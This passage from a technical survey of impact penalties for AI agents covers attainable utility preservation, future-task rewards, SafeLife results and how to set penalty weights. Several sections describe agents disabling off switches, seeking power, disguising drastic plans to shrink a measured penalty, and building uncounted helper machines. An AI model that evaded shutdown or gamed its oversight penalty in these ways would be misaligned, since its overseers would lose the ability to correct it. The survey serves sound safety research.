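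Someone also has to write a list for every task, which is the kind of work that low impact was supposed to make unnecessary. Tool developers can supply some of the information. Kovalenko and Redchych note that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, although these marks are advisory under the specification.

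## Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve

Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for changes in its own abilities, so it doesn't need a list of authorised changes. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) consider a designer who has made a mistake in the reward and will correct it once the agent misbehaves. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already wrecked the machine it was supposed to run. The designer doesn't yet know what the corrected goal will be, but wrecking the machine would interfere with many goals, probably including the right one. Turner and colleagues therefore give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalise it for any change in how well it could pursue them.

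### The formula

The agent never has to pursue the auxiliary goals and only estimates how well it could. Let Rᵢ be the reward for auxiliary goal i. The value function Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent would earn under that goal if it took action a in state s and from then on did whatever served the goal best:

Qᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the agent's next actions a′, and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If the next state depends on chance, the last term is an average. Write ∅ for doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes over all auxiliary goals, whether they are gains or losses:

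Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total value the agent could attain if it did nothing now,

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s),

where R is the reward for its actual task. The comparison is with skipping only the current action, so this is a stepwise baseline, and doing nothing never incurs a penalty.

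In this example, a cleaning robot has three auxiliary goals: putting flowers in a vase, tidying an office, and stacking boxes in a store room that somebody else usually has to unlock. The middle columns show the value the robot could attain under each goal after each of three possible actions.

| Action | Flowers | Office | Store room | Total change | Penalty with weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
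| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0.5λ |
| Take the master key | 10 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 0.5λ |

With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, breaking the vase and taking the key would each subtract about 0.34 from the reward. Suppose the robot's task earns 1 point and γ is 0.996. Finishing one step sooner is then worth about 0.004 points, so the robot won't break a vase to save a few steps. But if it can't finish the task without the key, it will take the key.

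### Why gains count as well as losses

The last row of the table shows why this penalty matters for aggressiveness. An agent that gathers money, access or computing power becomes better at nearly any goal, so the penalty applies as soon as it gains them, before it has used them to damage anything. A penalty on effort would apply only to the walk to the key cupboard. If the designer penalised only losses, the agent would incur no penalty for taking the key.

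The method penalises changes in what the agent could achieve, not force itself. A robot can swing a hammer through empty air at full strength without penalty, because the swing doesn't change its abilities. But the method does penalise useful improvements, even when the designer would welcome them.

Dividing by Scale makes the penalty much smaller for a gradual gain in power than for a sudden one. Scale grows with the agent's abilities, so each further step counts for less. An agent that multiplies its attainable value by ten in a single step incurs a penalty of 9λ. If it gets there in many tiny steps, and its abilities don't change when it pauses, the penalties add up to about λ ln 10, or 2.3λ. If the designer leaves out Scale, splitting the gain into small steps doesn't reduce the penalty, because the changes add up to the same total, as they did under the absolute-value penalty.

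Turner and colleagues use the example of an off switch to justify penalising gains. People must be able to stop the agent to correct it, but an agent that predicts its own shutdown has a reason to hide or disable the switch. The agent can pursue the auxiliary goals better if it stays on than if it is off, so a penalty on losses alone would not penalise evading shutdown, however large λ is. If gains are also penalised, evading shutdown is one of the most heavily penalised things the agent can do. The penalty doesn't encourage the agent to shut itself down either, because that would also change almost every attainable value.

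Timing can defeat this penalty. In a small example from Turner and colleagues, the only auxiliary goal earns 1 point for every step the agent is on, and the agent shuts down unless it disables the off-switch within its first two steps. With γ at 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250 points. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, the formula compares this with waiting one step and then doing whatever best serves the auxiliary goal, which is to disable the switch at the second step. The two values are nearly the same. Turner and colleagues put the difference at 1 point, but by the rules of the example it should be zero, since an agent that waits and then disables the switch is never off.

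The inaction rollouts described earlier fix this. The agent simulates doing nothing for several more steps after either choice. If it disabled the switch, it is still on at the end of the simulation, with 250 points attainable. If it left the switch alone, it is off, with nothing attainable. The difference is now 250 points, but the agent needs a model of the world to calculate it.

### Five small worlds

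Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. If the agent takes the direct path to the goal, it pushes a crate irretrievably into a corner in the first and bumps into a person pacing back and forth in the second. The third contains the off switch. In the fourth, the agent earns its reward by saving a vase on a conveyor belt and may then put it back. In the fifth, the agent can block a pallet that is moving toward a person. The researchers gave the agent 1 point for completing the task and subtracted 2 points if it caused the side effect, a penalty the agent couldn't observe.

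The auxiliary goals were 30 reward functions, each giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. Most of the penalised agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world. One version had no model and learned everything by trial and error.

| Agent | Worlds failed |
|---|---|
| Full method | None |
| No model, so no rollouts | Off switch |
| Only losses penalised | Off switch |
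| Compared with the starting state | Off switch, pallet |
| Compared with never having acted | Vase |
| Relative reachability | Off switch, vase |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |

The agent without a penalty passed the vase and pallet tests because it had no reason to misbehave there. Those two worlds test for harm that the penalty itself causes, and two of the variants did worse in them than the unpenalised agent. In the off-switch world, the agent can't both reach its goal and leave the switch alone, so it has to give up the task to get a perfect result.

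The random goals probably contribute little to the full method's success. Relative reachability used a different baseline and counted only losses, and Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and also counted gains. They thought the practical advantage of their own method was that it needed less computation, because it requires one value function per auxiliary goal, while relative reachability compares every pair of states.

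The version without a model caused the side effect in the crate world again as λ became small. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal in any world where doing so ended the episode. None of the auxiliary goals is attainable after the episode ends, so the penalty equals Scale and the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. This version also left the off switch alone only when λ was above 1, so any λ large enough to make it accept shutdown also stopped it from finishing its task in those worlds.

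Performance also depended on the discount factor, γ. When γ was low, the attainable values depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so ordinary movement incurred a large penalty. In the crate world, performance was best when γ was about 0.996 and fell as γ approached 1, because the auxiliary values became harder to learn.

As few as five random goals were enough to prevent the side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the attainable values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. If they didn't, a designer would need an enormous number of random goals before one resembled "leave the crate where someone can move it". But these worlds had only dozens of states, and one action could ruin a large share of them.

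### SafeLife

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced SafeLife, a test of side effects that adds an agent who can walk around the grid and create or destroy cells. SafeLife has billions of states, and a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. Wainwright and Eckersley judged that attainable utility preservation needed further research before anyone could use it in large, changing environments.

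Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried it the following year in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The agent earned reward for building patterns of grey cells in marked areas or, in one task, for removing red cells. The levels also contained green patterns, which didn't affect the reward. To measure side effects, the researchers calculated how far the green cells would have to be moved at the end of an episode to match the arrangement they would have had without the agent. Disturbing a single pattern typically added about 4 to this score.

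A reward function that gave each of billions of states its own random value would be hopeless to learn, so a neural network produced the auxiliary goal instead. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. The network then learned to compress each image from this period into a single number and to reconstruct the image from that number as well as it could. The number had no intended meaning, and nobody told the network about green cells, but it served as the reward for the only auxiliary goal. Over the next million steps, the agent learned how much of this reward it could attain from different situations. It then started on the real task, with λ rising linearly from 0.001 to 0.1 to keep the agent from getting stuck standing still.

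The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

When the agent had to remove red cells, the method prevented only a quarter of side effects, its lowest rate. It reduced reward the most in levels with many green cells.

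A much simpler penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the start of the episode, did better on side effects in both of those tasks. In three of the four tasks, almost nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so counting changed cells comes close to measuring side effects directly. In the fourth, where cells appear at random, the agent under this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

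The simple penalty also earned less reward in the other tasks, and a result in the same paper helps to explain why. Suppose the agent can get from one state to another in at most k steps, and back again in at most k steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value attainable under any goal differs between the two states by at most

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

SafeLife used γ = 0.97, so no attainable value could exceed 33.3. A move that the agent can undo in one step changes an attainable value by at most 1, and one that takes ten steps to undo changes it by at most 8.8. The agent can therefore push crates around with little penalty as long as it could put them back, whereas the simple penalty counts every displaced crate in full.

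The method's effect on speed varied. With many green cells, episodes lasted about 780 steps on average with the penalty and 472 without it. With cells appearing at random, the penalised agent took 67% as long as the unpenalised one and earned more task reward. A penalty can't increase the task reward of an optimal agent, but these agents were still learning, and Turner and colleagues suspect the penalty happened to guide them toward useful behaviour.

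They also varied the settings on the task with few green cells. Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more conservative, and at still higher weights it stopped moving. One auxiliary goal worked well, while four or eight worked poorly, which was the opposite of the pattern in the gridworlds. The researchers could not explain this. In these runs, the default settings kept 98% of the unpenalised agent's reward but left just over half of its side effects, compared with 28% in the main experiment on the same task. The size of the benefit evidently depends a good deal on which levels the agent gets.

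Most of the agents were trained and tested on the same eight levels. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but at every number even the worst penalised version had fewer than the unpenalised agent. The method also does little to prevent harm during training, because the agent learns to avoid serious mistakes partly by making them.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

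Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar measure by asking why side effects matter. Their answer is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They imagine an unknown second task that begins wherever the first one ends and consists of reaching a randomly chosen state. An agent that has broken the vase can't earn any reward from a future task that involves the vase.

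The simplest version rewards the agent for being able to reach as many states as possible, as soon as possible. It therefore also gives the agent a reason to snatch the customer's sushi. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent, which has followed the baseline policy (such as doing nothing) since the beginning. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached its goal, and whichever arrives first has to wait. If the real agent needs N steps and the reference agent needs N′, the credit is

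γ^max(N, N′).

The agent's extra reward is λ times the average credit over all possible tasks, apart from a factor that depends on whether the current task has ended. Suppose the reference agent needs four steps for each task it can do.

| What has happened | N | N′ | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 4 | 4 | γ⁴ |
| The agent broke the vase the task requires | Never | 4 | 0 |
| The customer ate the sushi the task requires | Never | Never | 0 |
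| The agent snatched the sushi from the customer | 4 | Never | 0 |
| The agent took a key that shortens the route | 2 | 4 | γ⁴ |

Snatching the sushi earns nothing, because the reference agent let the customer eat it. More generally, this term gives the agent no reason to interfere in a deterministic world. The larger of N and N′ is at least N′, so the credit is at most γ^N′, which the agent gets by following the baseline policy. In a random world, the two agents can end up in different situations even if both do nothing, so this proof no longer applies.

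The last row shows that the method is weak at restraining aggressive behaviour. Taking the key neither earns extra credit nor loses any, so the agent is free to take it if that helps with the current task. The same goes for disabling an off switch, because a reference agent that has been shut down can't complete any future task. Attainable utility preservation would penalise both.

Krakovna and colleagues compared their future-task method with a reward for being able to return to the starting state, which has the same weakness as unreachability when a task requires something irreversible. In a puzzle where the agent collects coins that then disappear, an agent with this reward pushed all the boxes into irrecoverable positions. In a puzzle with two boxes, an exact version of the future-task method left both usable, but it ran out of memory with three. A version that estimated the rewards with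 a neural network could handle three boxes but ruined about one per episode on average.

### Later evidence

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), brings together the gridworld and SafeLife studies. Turner presents attainable utility preservation as a way to reduce an agent's impact, but writes that the thesis offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. He also proves that in a broad range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation, and that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of goals that favour seeking it. This gives a reason to expect difficulty, because a penalty on gaining power has to outweigh an incentive that most goals create.

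A limited search found no test of attainable utility preservation or the future-task method on language-model agents in 2025 or 2026. The closest work it found was *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which tests a method related to attainable utility preservation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text adventure games and rated each available action by how much it would help to win. Five overseers, all using the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the same actions for qualities such as honesty and avoiding harm. An action's penalty was the total difference between the overseers' ratings of it and their ratings of the least objectionable action. The penalty's weight rose after ethical violations and fell otherwise, to keep violations near a chosen rate.

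With a target of 10%, violations in one game fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49, a difference well within the variation between runs. In another game, violations fell from 30% to 8.2%, but the reward fell by about a quarter. These results concern how overseers rated an action, not what the agent could do after taking it. An action that gained the agent a lot of power would incur no penalty if the overseers rated it the same as the safest alternative.

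Overman and Bayati tested attainable utility preservation itself, with a fixed weight, but only in a gridworld. The agent had to cross a field without stepping on eight species of living things, which were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Its auxiliary goals were to avoid harming each species, so the designers had told it what to protect. In sample runs of 70 steps, it harmed 88 creatures in summer and 19 in winter, and it once stood still for 33 steps in winter, when there was little around to harm. An agent whose weight adjusted to recent harm never waited longer than 14 steps. It harmed 61 creatures in summer and 55 in winter, slightly more in total, but it also explored more of the field. In longer runs with similar violation rates, it earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed-weight agent.

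## Choosing the weight: between inactivity and excessive force

A designer who has settled on a penalty still has to choose its weight. If the weight is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the penalty hardly restrains the agent. The designer can start with a high weight and lower it slowly until the agent does something useful. This works well if small changes in the weight make small changes in behaviour. But some agents go straight from doing nothing to a drastic plan, because no weight makes them prefer a moderate one.

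### Turning down the dial

Armstrong and Levinstein describe this procedure and doubt that it is safe. Because nobody knows the right weight in advance, the designer can't tell how quickly to approach it. The designer might lower the weight a million times without any effect, then skip the safe range on the next step and cause something dangerous. Lindner and colleagues add that steps of a fixed size may skip the safe range on every attempt. With a powerful agent, the designer may not be able to correct the mistake in time, because the first sign of it could be a drastic plan already under way.

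Armstrong and Levinstein's main objection is that there may be no safe range of weights. Once people can tell that the AI has acted, they may report and discuss it, and this could affect economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. An AI that could predict these effects would count them as its own impact, so it would have to either do nothing or have a large impact, whatever the weight.

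### Three plans

Both problems appear in a small example. An agent can do nothing or carry out either a modest plan or a drastic one, and it picks the option with the highest score.

| Plan | Benefit | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest | 6 | 2 | 6 − 2λ |
| Drastic | 10 | 5 | 10 − 5λ |

The agent does nothing when the weight λ is above 3, follows the modest plan when λ is between 4/3 and 3, and follows the drastic plan when λ is below 4/3. A designer who gradually lowers λ from a high value therefore sees the modest plan before the drastic one.

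If the modest plan's penalty is raised to 3.5, the plan beats doing nothing only when the weight λ is below 1.71, and it beats the drastic plan only when λ is above 2.67. No λ meets both conditions, so the agent never chooses the modest plan. As λ is lowered, the agent does nothing until λ falls below 2, and then it carries out the drastic plan.

| Penalty for the modest plan | Weights at which the agent chooses it |
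|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 to 3 |
| 2.5 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| 2.9 | 1.90 to 2.07 |
| 3.5 | None |

At a penalty of 2.9, a designer who lowers the weight by a tenth at a time can step right over the range.

Plotting each plan as a point, with its penalty on the horizontal axis and its benefit on the vertical axis, shows why the range disappears. The convex hull of these points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Choosing a weight of λ is equivalent to lowering a straight line of slope λ from above until it touches a point. The line can stop at a corner of the hull, but not at a point below the hull's upper edge. Here, the line from "nothing" to "drastic" rises by 2 for each unit of penalty. If the modest plan has a penalty of 2, the line's height there is 4, so the plan's benefit of 6 puts it above the line. If its penalty is 3.5, the line's height is 7, so the plan lies below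 the line and no weight can select it.

A limit on the penalty avoids this problem. Suppose the designer rules out any plan with a penalty above 4 and lets the agent choose the most beneficial plan that remains. The agent then picks the modest plan whether that plan's penalty is 2 or 3.5. The designer still has to choose the limit, but any limit from 3.5 to just under 5 gives this result in both versions.

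### When small changes in the weight are safe

In the one-step case with a target at 10, the best action is 10/(1 + λ). Raising the weight from 1 to 1.1 reduces the action from 5 to 4.76. Every action between 0 and 10 is best at some weight.

This case differs from the sudden jump in how much benefit the agent gets for each additional unit of penalty. In the one-step case, that return falls steadily as the action grows. It also falls in the first version of the three plans, where the modest plan brings 3 units of benefit per unit of penalty and moving up to the drastic plan brings only 1.33 per further unit. In the second version the return rises from 1.71 to 2.67, so any weight low enough to make the modest plan worthwhile makes the drastic plan even more attractive. A KL penalty on a single rare action is close to the borderline between falling and rising returns, so the agent's behaviour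 changes abruptly there too.

A fixed penalty for being noticed can produce rising returns. Suppose that in the first version, any action adds 3 to the penalty because people will talk about it. The modest plan's penalty rises to 5 and the drastic plan's to 8. The agent now switches directly from doing nothing to the drastic plan as the weight falls past 1.25.

Armstrong and Levinstein address this problem by exempting the effect the designer wants from the penalty. In one example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random process picks one instead. The impact measure compares only worlds in which the chosen stock later beats all the others. Without the AI, this happens by luck one time in a thousand, so the AI can make success far more likely without adding to its measured impact, but it would still incur a penalty for taking over the stock exchange. The exemption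 requires the designer to specify the wanted effect precisely. A broader version exempts everything in the AI's message, so it doesn't penalize harm the message causes.

A designer can also change the form of the penalty. Squaring the penalties of 3.5 and 5 gives 12.25 and 25, and the modest plan then wins at weights between 0.31 and 0.49. Squaring raises the larger penalty more, so the return falls again.

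In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tested a squared penalty and several other curved penalties in four gridworlds. In one, where the agent has to move a box without trapping it in a corner, the agent with the squared penalty averaged about −15 during training on a score that combined the task and side effects. When the researchers multiplied the side-effect signal by 10, which multiplies the squared penalty by 100, the agent's average rose to about 11, so even a better form of penalty still needed a suitable weight.

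Another of their agents took the logarithm of gains and the exponential of losses. Multiplying a gain by 100 then adds at most ln 100, or 4.6, to its transformed value, and the agent's average in the box world hardly changed when task rewards became 100 times larger. It did much worse when the side-effect signal became 100 times larger or smaller. All the agents eventually learned the tasks about equally well, so these differences reflect mistakes made during training.

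Smith and colleagues also warn of "decision paralysis". If an agent has dozens of objectives and refuses any action that harms one of them, it may find every action unacceptable. They suggest that the agent ask a person for help when the penalty rules out an action that a plain sum of the objectives would favour and no other usable plan remains. The experiments didn't test this, because their agents had only two objectives.

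### Adjusting the weight during training

Lindner and colleagues note that a penalty weight can be understood as a Lagrange multiplier, the number that gives a penalised problem the same solution as a constrained one. The designer can therefore state the constraint and let the training algorithm set the weight. If the constraint is a limit on the penalty, the algorithm raises the weight when the penalty exceeds the limit and lowers it when the penalty is below the limit.

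Such algorithms usually constrain an average, which can defeat the purpose. Suppose the modest plan in the three-plan example has a penalty of 3.5, and the average penalty is limited to 4. When the weight is just below 2, the agent carries out the drastic plan, exceeds the limit by 1, and the weight rises. When the weight is just above 2, the agent does nothing, its penalty is 4 below the limit, and the weight drops four times as far as it rose. The agent therefore carries out the drastic plan in about four rounds out of five. Its average penalty is 4, as required, and its average benefit is 8, higher than the modest plan's 6. A limit on every round would exclude the drastic plan, but the algorithm can't enforce such a limit just by changing the weight.

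Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, instead constrained performance, training agents to minimise effort while keeping the task reward above a floor. At first the task reward had nearly all the weight, so the agent learned the task in any way it could. Once its reward exceeded the floor, effort was given more weight until performance fell back toward the floor. Aractingi and colleagues similarly raised penalties during training to keep the agent from learning to stand still, but they used a fixed schedule, whereas here the timing depended on the agent's progress.

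They first trained simulated controllers on three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with a reward floor of 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1. The table shows average effort, with average reward in brackets.

| Task | No penalty | Standard reward, with a fixed penalty | Floor on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole | 1.92 (0.885) | 0.73 (0.895) | 0.30 (0.891) |
| Humanoid, standing | 37.2 (0.964) | 27.5 (0.952) | 5.6 (0.961) |
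| Humanoid, walking | 26.8 (0.953) | 29.6 (0.957) | 21.6 (0.869) |

On the first two tasks, the agents with a floor used far less effort for nearly the same reward. A walking humanoid can always save effort by slowing down, so its reward fell close to the floor. The fixed penalty came from the benchmark, and a better-tuned one might have narrowed the gap.

The researchers tuned the comparison more carefully with a simulation of Minitaur, a four-legged robot, on rough ground. The reward was forward speed, and the penalty was mainly the power used by the motors. They tried four fixed weights, both with unlimited reward for speed and with no extra reward above a target speed. These are the results without a target and with a target of 0.5 metres a second:

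| Fixed weight | Speed, no target | Power (W) | Speed, target 0.5 | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 61 |
| 0.001 | 1.25 | 775 | 0.63 | 251 |
| 0.0003 | 1.24 | 1,557 | 0.63 | 333 |
| 0.0001 | 1.24 | 1,656 | 0.76 | 808 |

With a floor of 0.5 and an adjustable weight, the robot moved at 0.55 metres a second and used 143 watts. Without a target, it either stood still or ran fast enough to finish the course early. This looks like the jump from doing nothing to the drastic plan.

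However, the robot probably stood still at a weight of 0.003 because it never learned to walk under that penalty. If the weight simply multiplies the power, standing still at that weight scores −0.16, while the gait from the run with the floor would have scored 0.55 − 0.003 × 143, or 0.12. By the same arithmetic, that gait beats both standing still and running at any weight from about 0.0011 to 0.0062, so 0.003 was within the useful range. A designer who sees a robot stand still may therefore lower a weight that was already suitable, and get a robot that runs.

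At four of the five target speeds, controllers trained with an adjustable weight used 32% to 49% less power than those trained with the fixed weight that came closest to the target. At the lowest target, 0.1 metres a second, they used more (127 watts compared with 104). When Bohez and colleagues trained single controllers to handle many speeds, no fixed weight worked well at every speed.

Another experiment compared one weight for the whole task with a weight that could differ between situations. With a single weight, the robot swung between moving too slowly and too fast during training before it settled. Separate weights kept it much closer to the target speed. They also make the minimum speed apply in each situation, so the robot can't make up for standing still by running later.

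A floor on performance guarantees that the agent does the job but doesn't limit how forcefully it acts. In the three-plan example, a floor of 5 selects the modest plan, but a floor of 7 selects the drastic one, however large its penalty. Bohez and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they had a robot trained for speeds up to 0.5 move at 0.6. It nearly reached that speed, but its power use rose from 361 to 774 watts, partly because its longer strides made its legs collide. For safety, the designer would want to limit the penalty the agent incurs instead. Overman and Bayati's more recent method takes this approach, but it controls only the average rate of violations, so individual violations can still occur.

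### A weight derived from uncertainty

The weight would be easier to choose if it stood for something the designer could measure. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied how a policy-maker should act when a policy's effect is uncertain, and his analysis gives a quadratic penalty a natural meaning.

Suppose an agent wants to move a distance g, and an action of size a moves it (b + e)a. Here b is the average effect of one unit of action, and e is an error with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The agent wants to minimise the expected square of the distance left over:

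E[(g − (b + e)a)²] = (g − ba)² + σ²a².

The last term is a quadratic action penalty with a weight of σ², although nobody added a penalty. The best action is

a = bg/(b² + σ²),

and if b is 1, this is the g/(1 + λ) of the one-step case. A weight of 1 is right for an agent whose typical error is as large as the average effect of its action, and a weight of 0.25 is right if the typical error is half as large.

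The Banque de France illustrates the idea with a remark by Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, about starting with a smaller dose of a medicine when unsure how strong it is. But an agent has less reason for this kind of caution as it learns, and a capable agent that predicts its effects accurately has almost none. If its typical error falls from 1 to 0.1, its best action goes from covering half the distance to its target to covering 99% of it.

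The derivation also shows when splitting an action into many small steps makes it safer. If the errors in N equal steps are independent, they partly cancel, and the expected loss from error falls to σ²A²/N for a total action of A. This matches the total from a quadratic penalty on each step. But if the agent is wrong about b itself, every step has the same error, and the loss stays at σ²A² however many steps it takes. The total penalty still falls as N grows, so it understates the danger unless the agent notices its mistake along the way and corrects it.

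Other kinds of uncertainty call for more force. The Banque de France cites Söderström's finding that a central bank should respond more aggressively if it doesn't know how long inflation shocks will last. A simple version shows why. Suppose any distance left over will be multiplied by 1 + e before the agent pays for it, where e again has an average of zero and a variance of σ². The expected cost of the remaining distance is then multiplied by 1 + σ². With an action penalty of weight 1, the best action is

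a = g(1 + σ²)/(2 + σ²),

which rises from half the distance when σ² is 0 to two thirds when it is 1. Giannoni, whom the bank also cites, found that judging policies by their worst outcome can favour aggressive ones.

People may also respond to the caution itself. The bank's researchers found that firms raise prices further if they expect a weak response to inflation. In the simplest version of their model, the central bank ends up acting just as forcefully as it would have without the caution, and inflation is further from its target.

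The biggest difficulty in applying Brainard's model to AI safety is estimating σ². A designer can estimate how much a motor's force varies by running it a thousand times, but has no data for a harm that nobody has thought of. Brainard's model also assumes that errors average out to zero and matter only because they move the agent away from its target, whereas side effects tend to be harmful on average and often leave the target untouched. For example, an agent that knows exactly how to reach the other side of the room has a σ² of zero but can still break the vase on the way.

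### A goal that the designer reveals later

In 2022, Turner and colleagues derived a weight from uncertainty about the goal instead of the action. In their model, the agent has only a probability for each possible reward until the designer later tells it which one is right. One of their examples is a restaurant that prepares ingredients before anyone has ordered, so that it can cook whatever customers ask for. As in attainable utility preservation, a side effect is harmful because it interferes with later goals.

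Let the agent have a probability p of learning the true goal at each step. Write R̄(s) for the reward of being in state s, averaged over the possible goals. Write V̄(s) for the average of the most reward the agent could earn from that state if it knew the goal. Turner and colleagues prove that, until it learns the goal, the agent should maximise the discounted sum of

(1 − p)R̄(s) + pV̄(s),

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ instead of γ. Dividing by 1 − p doesn't change the best policy, and it gives

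R̄(s) + (p/(1 − p))V̄(s).

The weight λ on preserving future ability is therefore p/(1 − p). If the designer expects to correct the agent after 11 steps on average, p is 1/11 and λ is 0.1. If the average is 101 steps, λ is 0.01. An agent that expects a correction soon should mostly keep its options open, while one that will never be corrected should just pursue its best guess about the goal. Lindner and colleagues quote an earlier suggestion by Turner and his co-authors that λ loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the reward may be. But in this model, λ depends only on when the correction will come, and doubt about the reward affects the probabilities of the possible goals instead.

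To check whether the model matches what people mean by side effects, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in two of the earlier gridworlds. They gave the agent a new goal after ten steps and compared its total score with that of an agent trained without a penalty. Across 1,000 random goals, the penalised agent did better on 78% in the crate world but only 49% in the world with the pacing person, and they couldn't explain the difference. When the true goal was to finish the task without the side effect, the penalised agent did far better in both worlds. They used a penalty weight of 0.01 that didn't come from the formula, so the experiment tested the general idea but not the derived weight.

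The designer still has to specify the possible goals and how likely each one is, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge is hard. The formula also rewards gains in ability, which attainable utility preservation penalises. If the cleaning robot's three auxiliary goals are treated as the possible true goals and p is 0.1, the weight is 1/9. Breaking the vase lowers the average attainable value from 6.67 to 3.33 and reduces the robot's score by 0.37. Taking the master key raises the average to 10 and increases the score by 0.37, whereas attainable utility preservation penalises both actions equally. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that increases its own abilities may prevent people from correcting it. Their model excludes this possibility by assuming that the agent can't influence when the correction comes.

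## How a capable agent could satisfy the penalty and still act forcefully

The weight restrains only the impact that the penalty measures, however carefully a designer chooses it. A capable agent may find a plan with a large impact and a small measured penalty, and a higher weight makes such a plan more attractive relative to plans with larger measured penalties. In the three-plan example, the modest plan had a benefit of 6 and a penalty of 2, and the drastic plan had a benefit of 10 and a penalty of 5. Suppose the agent can also disguise the drastic plan, which lowers the measured penalty to 0.5 but takes so much effort that the benefit falls to 3.

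| Weight λ | Plan the agent chooses | Measured penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.33 | Drastic | 5 |
| 1.33 to 2 | Modest | 2 |
| 2 to 6 | Drastic, disguised | 0.5 |
| Above 6 | Nothing | 0 |

The measured penalty falls at every stage, as it must for an exact optimiser. But when the weight passes 2, the agent goes back to the drastic plan.

The argument that a penalty makes an agent safe therefore needs several premises:

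1. Every dangerous plan incurs a large penalty.
2. The penalty counts every route by which the agent can affect the world.
3. The penalty adds up correctly over time and over several agents.
4. The agent can't alter how the penalty is computed.

If the goal is bounded and doing nothing incurs no penalty, a high enough penalty weight makes every dangerous plan score worse than doing nothing. This follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true.

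### When every action incurs the same penalty

A large penalty on dangerous plans helps only if useful plans receive a smaller one. Suppose a designer measures impact by counting the things an action affects. Twitching a thumb changes the gravitational pull on distant atoms very slightly, so in the long run a twitch affects as many things as a war does. Every plan then receives the maximum penalty, which leaves their ranking unchanged. If doing nothing is exempt, all other plans are still penalized equally, so the agent either stays idle or does what it would have done without a penalty.

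This follows from arithmetic, and the full-force controllers of Seyde and colleagues showed it on a small scale, since they lost the same half point per step whatever they did. There are only arguments about whether a powerful AI's impact measure would saturate like this. The most worrying possibility is that it would saturate late. A weak agent may connect each action with only a few nearby effects, so its plans receive different penalties and the penalty seems to work in testing. If the agent later learns that every action affects everything, its plans will all receive about the same penalty, which will stop guiding its choices just as the agent becomes most capable.

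Chaotic systems such as the weather create a similar problem, because almost any action disturbs them. If the measure counts displaced air molecules, an agent that will disturb the weather anyway can steer a hurricane into a city at no extra penalty.

Armstrong and Levinstein would count only the effects the AI can predict. This would penalize steering the hurricane, but it might not penalize releasing a poison whose victims the AI can't identify. Suppose the poison will kill 1,000 of a city's 10 million people at random. Each person's risk of death rises by only 0.01 percentage points, so a penalty based on the largest change for any one person would be close to zero, even though the expected number of deaths is 1,000. Counting predictable effects works only if the designer has chosen suitable variables, such as the expected number of deaths.

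A penalty with no maximum can't saturate, but extremely unlikely scenarios can dominate it. A scenario with a probability of one in a trillion and an impact of 10²⁰ adds 100 million to the expected penalty. An agent might then put nearly all its effort into making that scenario even less likely, in which case the penalty itself would make it act forcefully. To prevent this, the penalty must not grow faster than the probabilities shrink.

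### Helpers that the penalty doesn't count

An agent penalized for its own effort can reduce the penalty by building a machine to do the work. If a job takes 1,000 units of effort and building the machine takes 50, the agent is penalized for only 50, even if the machine then does the job a million times. Attainable utility preservation should do better because it penalizes increases in what the agent could achieve, and owning a powerful machine normally causes such an increase. But Armstrong found ways for the agent to build one without any measured increase.

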